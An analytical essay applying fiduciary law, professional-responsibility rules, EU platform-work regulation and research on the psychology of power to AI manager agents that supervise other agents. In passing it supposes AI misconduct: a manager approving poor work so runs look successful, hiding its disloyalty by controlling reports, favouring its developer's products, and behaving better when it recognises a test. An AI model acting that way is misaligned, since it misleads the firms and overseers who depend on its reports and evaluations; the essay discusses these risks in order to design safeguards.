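Melanie Leslie's reply, *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005), defends the flat ban on self-dealing by trustees. Shareholders can sell their shares, and they may notice trouble when the price falls. Trust beneficiaries usually have neither protection, and many know little about the trust's affairs. The trustee controls most of the evidence and can construct a respectable reason for almost any deal. Litigating whether a deal was in the beneficiary's best interest is also slow and expensive, so many beneficiaries would never sue. A flat ban is cheap to enforce, and a trustee with a good deal can ask the court or the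 beneficiaries to approve it in advance.

Their disagreement depends heavily on how well a court can recognise a bad act afterwards. Suppose that half of all conflicted acts help the beneficiary by 1 and the other half harm her by 3. A flat ban blocks them all, for an average of 0. If a court allows Langbein's defence, approves every good act and catches 90% of the bad ones, the average is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.35. If it catches only 40%, the average is −0.4. In this example, the defence is worth having only if the court catches more than two-thirds of the bad acts, before counting the cost of trials. The defence may also tempt more trustees to attempt bad acts. If the share of bad acts rises to 70%, the average gain falls to 0.09 even if the court catches 90% of them.

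Leslie's argument carries over better to an AI manager whose reasons are hard to inspect. By logging every message and command, it can leave a fuller record of its actions than most trustees do, but the record of its reasons is much less reliable. According to Kolt, what an AI agent knows and whether it reports that knowledge accurately are open scientific questions. If a manager has a stake in one worker's success and gives that worker all the best tasks, the manager's fluent explanation is weak evidence that it chose fairly.

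AI does offer Langbein evidence that no court has had. A judge cannot observe what a trustee would have done without the conflict of interest, but an engineer can run the same AI manager on the same case a hundred times with the conflict and a hundred times without it, then compare the choices. The comparison would show how the model tends to behave, but not why it made a particular choice, and a model that recognised the test might behave better during it. Still, good results could justify approving a class of conflicted decisions in advance, which is close to something Leslie already allows.

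A flat ban also works only if someone else can make the decision. An AI manager with a stake in which worker gets a contract can easily pass the choice to a person at the firm. Handing off the decision is much harder when a thief may be copying records and only the manager can disable the key in time.

### Proposals to treat AI agents as fiduciaries

Kolt, writing in early 2025, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. The user does not specify which customers to target or what kinds of transaction are acceptable, and nobody could write out every contingency. Kolt proposes a general duty of loyalty to fill such gaps, with a duty to disclose possible conflicts. He also raises the possibility of presuming that an agent is disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user.

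Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than applying it to software directly. Engineers can meet some of those goals through the interfaces that connect agents to other services, since a service can require authentication and reject requests. But Desai and Riedl find no equivalent in computer science of the fiduciary duties concerning loyalty and conflicts of interest, and argue that developers should include them in alignment work. They worry that treating software as a legal agent would help companies escape blame. Air Canada tried something similar when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

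Lange puts the duties on the developer or whoever controls how the system behaves. A company that profits from keeping people engaged has a conflict of interest when it also decides how its assistant responds to them, and he counts this as a breach of loyalty even if no user comes to harm. The company must eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise, it must keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, or else give up the activity. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would apply a fiduciary standard to the design of chatbots that present themselves as advisers. If payday lenders fund a platform, its assistant should disclose this to a user who asks about small-business loans. Erickson argues that the companies behind a tool can owe people a duty even if the tool itself cannot.

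A harder objection is that an AI agent may have no self-interest to restrain. Kolt grants that evidence of self-interested AI agents was limited, though growing, when he wrote, and that many failures of AI agents come from incompetence rather than bad motives. An order to hand over profits will not deter an agent that doesn't care about money. Giving agents financial interests so that penalties affect them could make matters worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's observation that this would create the very conflicts agency law tries to solve.

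The objection that an AI has no interests of its own counts more against the usual penalties than against the duty. Loyalty also forbids a fiduciary to put a third party ahead of the principal, which an agent can do without having interests of its own. Suppose a manager must choose between worker agents from its own developer and cheaper, equally good ones from a rival. If training has biased it towards its developer's products and it chooses them for that reason, the firm overpays, just as it would if a human buyer had taken a bribe. A manager may also have something that functions like an interest. If training rewarded it for runs that look successful, it may approve poor work because a rejection would make the run look worse. On Miller's theory, the duty does not depend on temptation, since the power belongs to the firm whatever the manager wants. But the threat of a later penalty may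 not change what the agent does, so someone has to build loyalty into it or prevent the conflict, for example by having a different reviewer grade the work.

### Whom a manager agent serves

In the shared-credential example, the firm gives the manager the power to lock the key, and expects and relies on the manager to use it for the firm, so the fiduciary analogy fits the manager's relationship to the firm well. Under the *Restatement*, only a person or an organisation can be a legal agent, so loyalty would be a norm for the manager's conduct, and the firm or the developer would answer for that conduct in court.

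Under agency law, as Kolt explains, an agent can typically appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt asks whether an AI subagent should make disclosures only to the agent that created it or also to the human principal. Fiduciary reasoning supports disclosure to the human as well, because an agent that controls every report can conceal its own disloyalty.

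The workers are not beneficiaries on these facts. The firm did not give the manager power over them for their sake, and the manager has not undertaken to act for them. The harm a lock would do to the four customers does not by itself make them beneficiaries either. They could be beneficiaries if the firm had undertaken to look after their affairs, as an investment adviser does. Otherwise they have to rely on their contracts and ordinary duties of care.

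In some arrangements a manager does owe loyalty to those below it. A manager might hold a human freelancer's pay in escrow, or tell her that it will find her the best-paid jobs available. It has then taken on a task for her benefit, and if she reasonably relies on it, Lange's test points towards a duty to her. Workers might also belong to different companies that have jointly put one manager in charge, which would make those companies what the *Restatement* calls coprincipals. If the manager cut off one company's worker to help another's, its duties to the two companies would conflict, even though it owes the worker itself nothing.

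Strict loyalty to those above can leave subordinates worse off. If a manager could save the firm money by giving a freelancer the least convenient shifts, loyalty to the firm would be a reason to do it, as long as the law and the freelancer's contract allowed it. A norm of fairness to subordinates therefore needs another basis, such as the duties that come with professional or public office, or a duty to an AI worker for its own sake.

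Agency law also requires loyalty from every agent, however junior. Neither a manager nor a worker that buys supplies for the firm may take a secret commission. To that extent fiduciary law fits the uniform standard, since it separates people who act for someone else from people who act for themselves, and a manager and its workers all act for the firm. *Meinhard* goes further, because Salmon owed more than his partner due to his control. A manager agent has similar control when it receives all the workers' reports and decides what the firm hears, so it should tell the firm more than a worker has to, including about its own conflicts and mistakes. A defender of the uniform standard can reply that this extra duty comes from having the information, and that a worker who alone discovered the theft would have to disclose it too.

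## Extra duties of supervisors, judges and automated managers

Fiduciary duties protect the person a manager serves. Other areas of law give extra duties to powerful parties such as prosecutors, judges, dominant companies and lawyers who run firms. They owe these duties to those they accuse, judge, compete with or supervise, though the triggers and enforcement differ a good deal.

### Lawyers who supervise others

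American states write their own rules of conduct for lawyers, mostly by adapting the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Model Rule 5.1 covers lawyers with managerial authority in a firm or direct authority over another lawyer, and North Dakota Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* follows it closely. A managing lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep all its lawyers in compliance with the rules, and a direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that each lawyer she supervises complies. Rule 5.3 extends these duties to paralegals and other nonlawyers. It also covers outside vendors, such as a company that stores client files, according to the notes to Vermont's version, *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 5.3*.

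Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* (2022), a supervisor is also responsible for a subordinate's misconduct if she ordered it or knowingly approved it, or if she learned of it in time to limit the damage and failed to take reasonable steps. A colleague of equal rank who learned of the misconduct might have to report it but would not be responsible for it. The supervisor breaks no rule, however, if an associate secretly steals from a client despite sensible controls.

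The ABA does not define "reasonable efforts". Cognella's *A Lawyer's Obligation to Supervise Their Subordinates*, a textbook chapter, lists some policies the ABA recommends, such as procedures for detecting conflicts of interest, tracking deadlines and accounting for clients' money. State disciplinary bodies can reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer who does not meet this standard.

Under Model Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer must obey the rules even when ordered to break them, but she commits no violation if she follows her supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question. The supervisor, who has more information and more power to prevent harm, is therefore responsible for such questions. By the same reasoning, a manager agent would be responsible for a worker's data leak if it noticed the leak in time to act but let the work continue.

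### Prosecutors and the people they accuse

Rule 3.8 applies to prosecutors because they hold the state's power to accuse. Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules* use the model rule's wording, under which a prosecutor must not pursue a charge she knows lacks probable cause. She must make reasonable efforts to see that the accused knows how to get a lawyer, and must disclose in good time any evidence that tends to show innocence or make the offence less serious. A defence lawyer has no matching duty, and if her client admits his guilt, she must generally keep it secret.

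The comment to Maine's rule, *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 3.8*, attributes the difference to the prosecutor's double role as advocate and government official. Her special powers oblige her to protect every citizen's rights, including the defendant's. Unlike loyalty to a client, this duty extends to the person she is trying to convict.

The disclosure duty in Rule 3.8 is also wider in one respect than the constitutional rule from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). *Brady* covers only material evidence, roughly evidence that could have changed the result. For the Defense, a magazine for Pennsylvania defence lawyers, points out that Rule 3.8 covers all favourable evidence. Some state courts, however, read the two rules as equivalent. The wider duty helps in practice because a prosecutor convinced of a defendant's guilt is badly placed to decide which evidence might have changed a jury's mind.

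A prosecutor may act on probable cause, a fairly low threshold, because a court will later require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. A manager agent that suspects a worker, investigates it, locks it out and records the failure acts as both prosecutor and judge. If it used the prosecutor's threshold with no later hearing, it would lack the safeguard that justifies such a low threshold.

Courts can overturn a conviction when a prosecutor has hidden important evidence, but the prosecutor is less likely to face personal consequences. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the US Supreme Court gave prosecutors absolute immunity from damages claims over bringing a case and presenting it in court. The justices pointed to professional discipline as a remaining check on prosecutors, but critics have long complained that disciplinary bodies seldom discipline them.

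### Judges who must step aside

A federal judge must withdraw from any case "in which his impartiality might reasonably be questioned", even if nobody has proved that the judge is biased, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. The statute also lists grounds for withdrawal, including personal knowledge of disputed facts and any financial interest in a party, however small. The people who appear before a judge cannot choose another one or ignore the ruling, so the law protects both the result and their reasons for trusting the court.

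A judge who owns shares in one of the parties may not decide the case, even if she is 99% sure of the right decision. This duty therefore differs from a demand for more evidence.

The weakness is that judges usually rule on their own impartiality first. Appeal courts then ask only whether the judge abused her discretion, as the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Diamondstone v. Macaluso* (1998). Supreme Court justices lack even that check. In 2004 Justice Antonin Scalia went duck hunting with Vice President Dick Cheney while Cheney was a party to a case before the court. Scalia refused to withdraw, saying he did not believe anyone could reasonably question his impartiality. The law review note *Duck Hunting, Deliberating, and Disqualification* uses the episode to criticise the statute.

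Judges also have a duty to decide the cases that come to them. The Federal Judicial Center weighs this duty against the duty to withdraw in its guide to disqualification. Under the "rule of necessity", a judge with a conflict of interest may hear a case if every other judge would have the same conflict. The Supreme Court relied on this rule in 1980 to decide a case about federal judges' pay. A manager agent is in a similar position if it has a stake in one of the workers but is the only one that can lock a stolen credential.

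### Dominant firms

European competition law has the clearest example of an act that is lawful for one party and unlawful for another because of their positions. Michelin's Dutch subsidiary gave tyre dealers discounts that depended on yearly sales targets set for each dealer. A dealer close to its target late in the year had a strong reason to buy from Michelin rather than a rival. The European Commission (1981) fined the subsidiary 680,000 ECU (the euro's predecessor). In 1983 the European Court of Justice largely agreed, but reduced the fine. It held that dominance is not itself illegal, but that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. A small tyre maker could usually offer the same discounts lawfully, because dealers could easily ignore them.

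Abuse is an objective concept, so the firm does not need to intend any harm. *Manufacture française des pneumatiques Michelin v Commission of the European Communities* (2003), a later Court of First Instance case about discounts offered by Michelin's French subsidiary, confirmed this. The Commission can fine an offender up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the firm can challenge the decision in court.

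Market power triggers a firm's extra duties, and regulators have to measure it. In September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first full guidelines on how dominant firms unlawfully exclude competitors. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% market share. For some practices, such as exclusive dealing, the Commission presumes harm unless the firm shows otherwise. In *Competing Too Well* (2026), Abbott objects that the guidelines still leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful.

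Supporters of both standards can use this example. The duty attaches to a position, as an asymmetric standard requires, but the position matters because it changes the effect of the discount. The competition lawyer Allendesalazar suggests that "special responsibility" would be less controversial if it served only to alert a company that its practices might exclude rivals, and did not define abuse. On that reading, power is a reason to check the likely effects, and the test for harm is the same for everyone. A manager agent could likewise treat its authority as a sign that an ordinary decision may have unusual consequences.

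### What an office permits

Philosophers call the study of such duties role morality. On one view, a role mainly adds obligations. Michael Hardimon's "Role Obligations" (1994) defines these as moral requirements that attach to an institutional role and whose content comes from the role's function. For example, a judge must be impartial because courts exist to settle disputes fairly. Someone who accepts the job accepts that duty, whatever her private opinion of a defendant.

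Many positions of authority also permit acts that would otherwise be wrong. A judge may send a thief to prison for two years, but a private citizen who locked the same thief in a cellar for that long would be a kidnapper. It is hard to explain what makes such acts permissible.

Arthur Applbaum doubts that a role can by itself permit an act that would otherwise be wrong. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), he considers Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, beheaded him in 1793 and later executed many of the revolutionaries. Sanson's best defence is that he was a professional doing his job, and that an execution is not a murder. Applbaum replies that a role can give an act a new description without removing the old one. A lawyer who leads a jury to believe something false may call it testing the prosecution's case, but she has still misled the jury. The permission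 has to come from an argument that the people subjected to the act could accept, for example that they consented to the practice or share fairly in its benefits.

Michael Walzer argues that holding office can require someone to do wrong, and that the act is still wrong when the office requires it. In "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), he imagines a leader who must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in a city. The leader believes torture is always wrong but orders it to save lives. Walzer thinks the leader may have done what he ought to do and still be guilty, and that a good leader would know he was guilty. He also observes that the state usually punishes people who break the law for moral reasons, but that usually no one punishes a leader who breaks moral rules for reasons of state.

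Walzer's example shows why a powerful office needs some form of reckoning afterwards, even if one rejects his conclusion on the ground that an act cannot be both right and wrong once every consideration has been counted. Applbaum's argument applies more directly to manager agents. A firm may give its manager the power to lock out a worker, perhaps because everyone who joins the system accepts that possibility. That does not permit the manager to lie to the worker about the reason. Each permission needs its own justification, and "managing" is too broad a description to supply one.

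### Stricter or different

The norms for prosecutors and judges are better described as different than as stricter. Their offices allow them to accuse and imprison people, which others may not do, but set conditions on how they do it. "Stricter" fits supervising lawyers and dominant firms better, because the law mostly adds duties to their position.

A manager agent resembles the judge in this respect. A worker that finds a way to lock the shared credential should not use it, even if it is 99% sure the credential is being misused, because nobody gave it that decision. The manager may lock the credential on less evidence. It therefore has more freedom to act than a worker, but stricter duties to the workers before and after it acts, such as giving reasons and a fair review.

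Calling this whole set of duties and permissions "stricter" could mislead the people who train the model. If they teach it that special rules apply when it is in charge, it may learn the special permissions as readily as the special duties. One rule could also cover both the worker and the manager: use only the powers you have been given, for the purpose for which you have them. Under this uniform standard, the two would behave differently because they have different permissions. The prosecutor's duty of disclosure is harder to derive from this rule, because honest use of the power to accuse does not obviously require it.

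### When software already manages people

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), sets rules for automated management. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work by individuals, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

| When | What the platform owes the worker |
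|---|---|
| By the first working day | Notice of the automated systems, the main factors they use and the grounds for suspending an account |
| When it suspends or closes an account | A decision by a human being, with written reasons no later than the day it takes effect |
| After the worker asks for a review | A reasoned written reply within two weeks |
| If the decision broke the worker's rights | Correction within two weeks of the decision, or compensation if correction is impossible |

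The platform must also evaluate the effects of these systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. The people who carry out this oversight need the training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Otherwise, a reviewer who fears for her job may approve every decision the software makes. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise defines human oversight as active involvement, in which a person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

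Other provisions bar platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from using data to predict whether they will join a union. Workers must have a private channel for talking to each other, which the platform may not monitor. If a worker is dismissed after exercising her rights and presents facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason.

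Wrongful suspensions are common enough to justify such rules. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the companies later cleared almost half of those workers of wrongdoing. The respondents may not be typical, but if the figures are even roughly right, these systems suspend workers on quite weak evidence.

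The requirement for a human decision could cause harmful delay in an emergency, and the directive has no express exception for urgent cases. If the four workers in the shared-credential example were couriers, and locking the key suspended their accounts, the manager would have to wake a person before acting, while the thief went on copying records. A firm could keep someone on call, or design its systems to block a suspicious request without suspending anyone. The firm would have to prepare either solution in advance, because the manager could not do so during the emergency.

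Existing privacy law has similar limits, and in August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber's software had, without human involvement, suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings. *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that Uber called the fine disproportionate, said it concerned historic practices, and plans to appeal. The fine came six years after more than 170 drivers complained through a French human rights group.

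EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. Germany's upper house of parliament had asked the government for a draft that autumn, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing protections.

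The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million for passing its whistleblower law late. Until a state writes the directive into national law, its workers generally cannot enforce it against a private platform, though the GDPR still protects them.

The directive places every duty on the company rather than the software, and it protects only human workers. It therefore doesn't cover a manager agent that suspends another AI agent, even if a human customer loses service as a result.

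### Norms with nobody to enforce them

All these duties depend on institutions to enforce them. Lawyers can lose their licences, judges answer to higher courts, dominant firms answer to regulators, and platforms answer to both courts and regulators. No such institution enforces a norm that a developer trains into a manager agent. This leads to the objection that the norm is only a good intention, and that calling it a "duty" gives people false confidence.

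Wrongful suspensions illustrate the objection. Let *r* be the share of wrongly suspended workers who receive usable reasons, *c* the share of those who then contest the decision, and *v* the share of those contesting it whom a reviewer reinstates. If nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons, the share reinstated is *r* × *c* × *v*. With values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, that is 36%. Training the manager to give perfect reasons every time raises *r* to 1, but raises the share reinstated only to 40%. If the firm has no reviewer, *v* is zero and nobody is reinstated, however good the reasons. An AI worker whose run has ended cannot contest the decision, so *c* may also be zero unless someone else can complain for it.

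Enforcement also gives vague rules their meaning. Lawyers learn what "reasonable efforts" requires from years of disciplinary decisions. A manager agent with a norm to "supervise with reasonable care" has no comparable decisions about agents to consult, so it must rely on its own interpretation. If that interpretation is wrong, every copy of the model is likely to make the same mistake.

The comparison does not entirely favour humans. Supreme Court justices decide for themselves whether to withdraw, and prosecutors are rarely punished for misconduct, yet few people would abolish their duties for that reason. Training can also shape what a model does before it acts, whereas Uber was fined years after the drivers lost their income. A developer can test a model on thousands of cases before release, more than any bar examination covers, and withdrawing a faulty model removes every copy at once.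 But the developer has a commercial interest in keeping the model in service, so it is a poor substitute for an independent licensing body.

The objection about outside enforcement applies equally to a uniform standard, because nobody outside the model enforces its norms as a worker either. The lack of enforcement is more serious for a manager whose decisions nobody reviews. This is a reason to assign the manager a human reviewer first, and to treat a stricter norm as an addition to that review.

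Some professional duties would transfer to automated managers better than others because they are easier to check. A duty to be impartial is hard to check from outside, and Scalia's case shows how easily a person can convince himself that he has met it. A rule that the manager must hand over any decision about an agent whose success affects the manager's own evaluation is much easier to check, because a reviewer can see from the logs whether it did so. A reviewer can also check whether the manager wrote down its reasons when it acted, and whether it sent on any evidence it had recorded in the worker's favour. This check would miss evidence that the manager never recorded, so the firm would also need logs that the manager cannot edit.

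## What power does to people, and how much of it could carry over to a model

Many of the strict duties on trustees, judges and supervisors reflect an old suspicion that power makes people treat others worse, which psychologists have tested for more than fifty years. Their findings may matter for manager agents because language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about bosses, and because some of what changes people's conduct could also affect a machine that controls others.

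### Kipnis's managers

In "Does Power Corrupt?" (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers they could not see. Half could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them, while the rest could only try to persuade them. The workers were fictitious, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so both groups were judging the same work.

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that students with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 16% of them. Students without powers used persuasion every time, but they had no other option, so the comparison mainly shows that people use the means they have.

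The students' opinions of the workers are more informative. Students with powers rated the workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the lower they rated him. Students without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to his own motivation. Of the students without powers, 79% said they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 35% of those with powers. Each group had 14 students, so these percentages represent about eleven people and five people.

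Kipnis explained this as a chain of effects. A manager who can pay or threaten a worker does so. When the worker performs well, the manager attributes the effort to the money or the threat and gives the worker little credit. The manager then thinks less of the worker and stays distant from him.

MacLellan could not find a direct replication of Kipnis's study, and the experts he wrote to did not know of one. In his own pilot, seven students sent 28 messages to imaginary workers. Only two messages threatened punishment, but all four students with power over pay offered raises. Three of the seven openly doubted the workers existed. The pilot is far too small to overturn Kipnis's result, which also rests on very few people.

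### Power as an accelerator

In 2003, Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed a broader account, the approach-inhibition theory. Powerful people can get what they want more easily and have less to fear from others. According to the theory, they therefore notice rewards more, feel better, judge more quickly and act more freely. People without power watch for threats, think more carefully and hold back.

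According to the theory, power makes people more likely to act, but not necessarily to do harm. In *From power to action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) found that people who had held power in a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack. In two other experiments, people led to think about power were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan, and more likely to act in a social dilemma, whether the action helped or hurt others.

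In *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), Tyler Sabey and colleagues tested the theory on 813 samples with 269,534 participants and found good support for it. Power increased bold behaviour more than a lack of power increased caution, and most of the indirect effect on behaviour came through feelings rather than through attention or thought. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens tendencies a person already has. Powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive and make rash decisions.

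If power strengthens both good and bad tendencies, its average effect on kindness could be close to zero. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined studies of whether a temporary experience of power makes people more or less helpful. After adjusting for the share of women in each sample, they estimated an average effect on helpfulness of −0.09 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.10). Individual results varied much more than chance would explain.

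In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues offered an explanation for such variation. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, they measured moral identity, which is how central being fair, kind and honest is to a person's self-image. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. The researchers traced the difference to attention, since feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision and made the others less alert to it.

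### Imagined power and real power

Most of these experiments do not give anyone much power. Participants typically write about a time when they had power over someone, or receive the title of manager for half an hour. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) points out that both methods hint at what the researchers are studying, so participants may behave as they think a powerful person should. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A meta-analysis cannot remove it, because combining hundreds of studies with the same flaw only makes the biased estimate more precise.

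Some results have failed to replicate. Adam Galinsky and others reported in 2006 that remembering a time when they had power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Twenty universities repeated an experiment from that paper for the Many Labs 3 project (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) and found essentially no effect. Fraud has also cast doubt on the field. "Power increases hypocrisy" (2010) reported that people who felt powerful condemned other people's cheating more harshly but cheated more themselves. One of its three authors, Diederik Stapel, fabricated the data for many other papers, but the committee that investigated him found no evidence of fraud in this one.

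In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave 162 students control over points worth real money. Each student led one or three followers, who sat anonymously in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more so that the follower lost 60. Some leaders had an even more selfish option, which gained them 150 points and took 180 from their followers. The researchers did not label any option as selfish.

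| Followers | Most selfish option available | Chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 points | 39% |
| 3 | +50 points | 61% |
| 1 | +150 points | 59% |
| 3 | +150 points | 78% |

In a second experiment, everyone first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each, and 72 of them gained more power as they went. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who had gained power.

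These experiments clearly show that a larger opportunity leads to more selfish choices, but the leaders themselves may not have changed. Bendahan and colleagues kept the followers' total loss constant, so when a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, while three followers lost only 20 each. Some leaders may have found the smaller individual loss easier to justify. The most selfish option also tripled the gain, which could tempt someone whose values had stayed the same.

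When Giurge and colleagues used the same design with 177 leaders, the extra option again made leaders behave more selfishly. Having more followers made leaders rely less on principles of justice and the common good when they reasoned about moral problems. The evidence that this change in reasoning made them more selfish was only suggestive.

Feelings of power may still matter at work. Researchers writing on a London School of Economics blog describe a field experiment in which 108 managers did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful on five of ten workdays. The managers treated their colleagues more abusively on those days, although their actual authority did not change. Bendahan and colleagues varied real power and did not measure how it felt, so neither result can substitute for the other.

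The two methods also give conflicting results on whether good character protects people from the effects of power. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at first but still became more selfish with more power. DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people with a strong moral identity less selfish. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, which may explain part of the conflict. Still, if real power makes people more selfish when imagined power makes the same people less so, a developer should not take a model's good answers to hypothetical questions about being in charge as proof of how it would use real authority.

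### Two prisons

Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment at Stanford University became the most famous evidence that a role can make ordinary people cruel. He randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners in a university basement. The guards forced prisoners to do push-ups, restricted their use of the toilet and made them sleep on concrete. Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned fourteen. He presented the guards' cruelty as a natural result of putting them in that position.

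Thibault Le Texier examined the archives and interviewed 15 of the participants for "Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment" (2019). He found that the experimenters gave the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, didn't tell the guards that they too were subjects, and collected data in a biased and incomplete way. In "Rethinking the nature of cruelty" (2019), Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel also use archive material to show that the experimenters directly encouraged guards to act tough. They describe the tapes they relied on in "Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment", published in *Scientific American*.

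Two of those critics, Reicher and Haslam, had already run their own prison study with the BBC, described in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (2006). They randomly divided men into guards and prisoners for eight days, without coaching the guards to be harsh. The guards never identified with their role and were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually overcame them. The men then tried to run the prison as equals. When that began to fail, some of them wanted to impose a much harsher regime, and the others resisted less and less.

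Each study observed a single small group, so neither can show what power usually does. The BBC's participants also knew they were on television, and Reicher and Haslam have their own theory to defend, that people do harm when they identify with a group and its cause. But Le Texier worked independently of them, and the evidence of coaching is strong. The Stanford study is therefore better evidence about people who follow instructions than about people who hold power. For a manager agent, the closest equivalent to the coaching is a developer's standing instruction to keep workers under tight control.

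### Power as responsibility

Some people become more careful when others depend on them. In an experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), people divided tasks between themselves and a partner. According to Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017), thoughts of power led people who kept score in their relationships to give the partner more of the work, while people who cared more about others' needs took on more themselves. Overbeck and Park (2001) had people play a professor or a student in an email exchange. MacLellan reports that the professors later remembered more of the details, perhaps because they felt responsible for how the exchange went.

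Loyalty to the group seems to encourage responsibility in people with power. In a study of leaders and an experiment, *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* found that people with power felt more responsible than people without it when they identified strongly with their shared group. Culture may matter too. Nautilus describes research in which feeling powerful made European Americans think of entitlement and Asian Americans think of responsibility. The feeling also made the European Americans more selfish and the Asian Americans less so.

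Tost (2015) offers a way to reconcile this with the evidence that power corrupts. She distinguishes the automatic associations that the idea of power triggers from a conscious sense of having power over someone. The associations lead people to act boldly, while the conscious sense tends to make them feel responsible. An experiment that asks people to remember being powerful may trigger the associations without giving them anyone to feel responsible for.

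Giurge and colleagues review two results that are especially relevant to manager agents. Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) found that more power made people more self-interested, but this effect shrank when the other person was completely powerless. A worker agent that cannot appeal or leave is in that position, so a manager that copied this human pattern might treat it better than it would treat a worker with a little bargaining power. Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky (2015) found that power increased lying when the lie benefited the liar, but reduced it when the lie benefited someone else. A manager agent acts for a firm, so a fair comparison would be with people who use power on someone else's behalf, but most of the human experiments measure what people take for themselves.

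The evidence that power makes people feel responsible deserves the same scrutiny as the evidence that it corrupts them. Much of it also comes from studies in which people recall having power or play a role, and participants who play a professor may guess that they should be conscientious. People who feel responsible for others may still treat them badly.

### Which causes a model could share

Some of the ways power changes people almost certainly don't carry over to a model, because they depend on human biology. Bendahan and colleagues found that power increased selfish choices most among leaders with high testosterone. A language model has no hormones, and it did not evolve among rivals who competed for food and mates. It may therefore have no desire for status, even if it can write convincingly about wanting a promotion.

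In Sabey's meta-analysis, most of power's indirect effect on people comes through their feelings. A model may have internal states that work somewhat like feelings, but the human evidence gives no particular reason to expect those states to change when the model takes charge of other agents. If they don't change, power would not affect the model through the largest channel known in people.

A boss also behaves more freely because his staff cannot easily punish him. A running model usually faces no punishment as either a worker or a manager, so promotion does not free it from any threat. But it may have learned in training to behave better when its work seems likely to be graded. If managers are checked less than workers, a model could then behave worse as a manager, and from the outside this would look like the effect of impunity on people.

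Imitation is a much more plausible cause. A model learns to continue human text, and in that text bosses often give orders and lose patience. The same text includes management handbooks and accounts of good mentors, so imitation could make a model kinder as well as harsher. It also includes many retellings of the Stanford experiment, most of them from before 2019. A model playing a guard might reproduce the popular story, although the archives contradict it.

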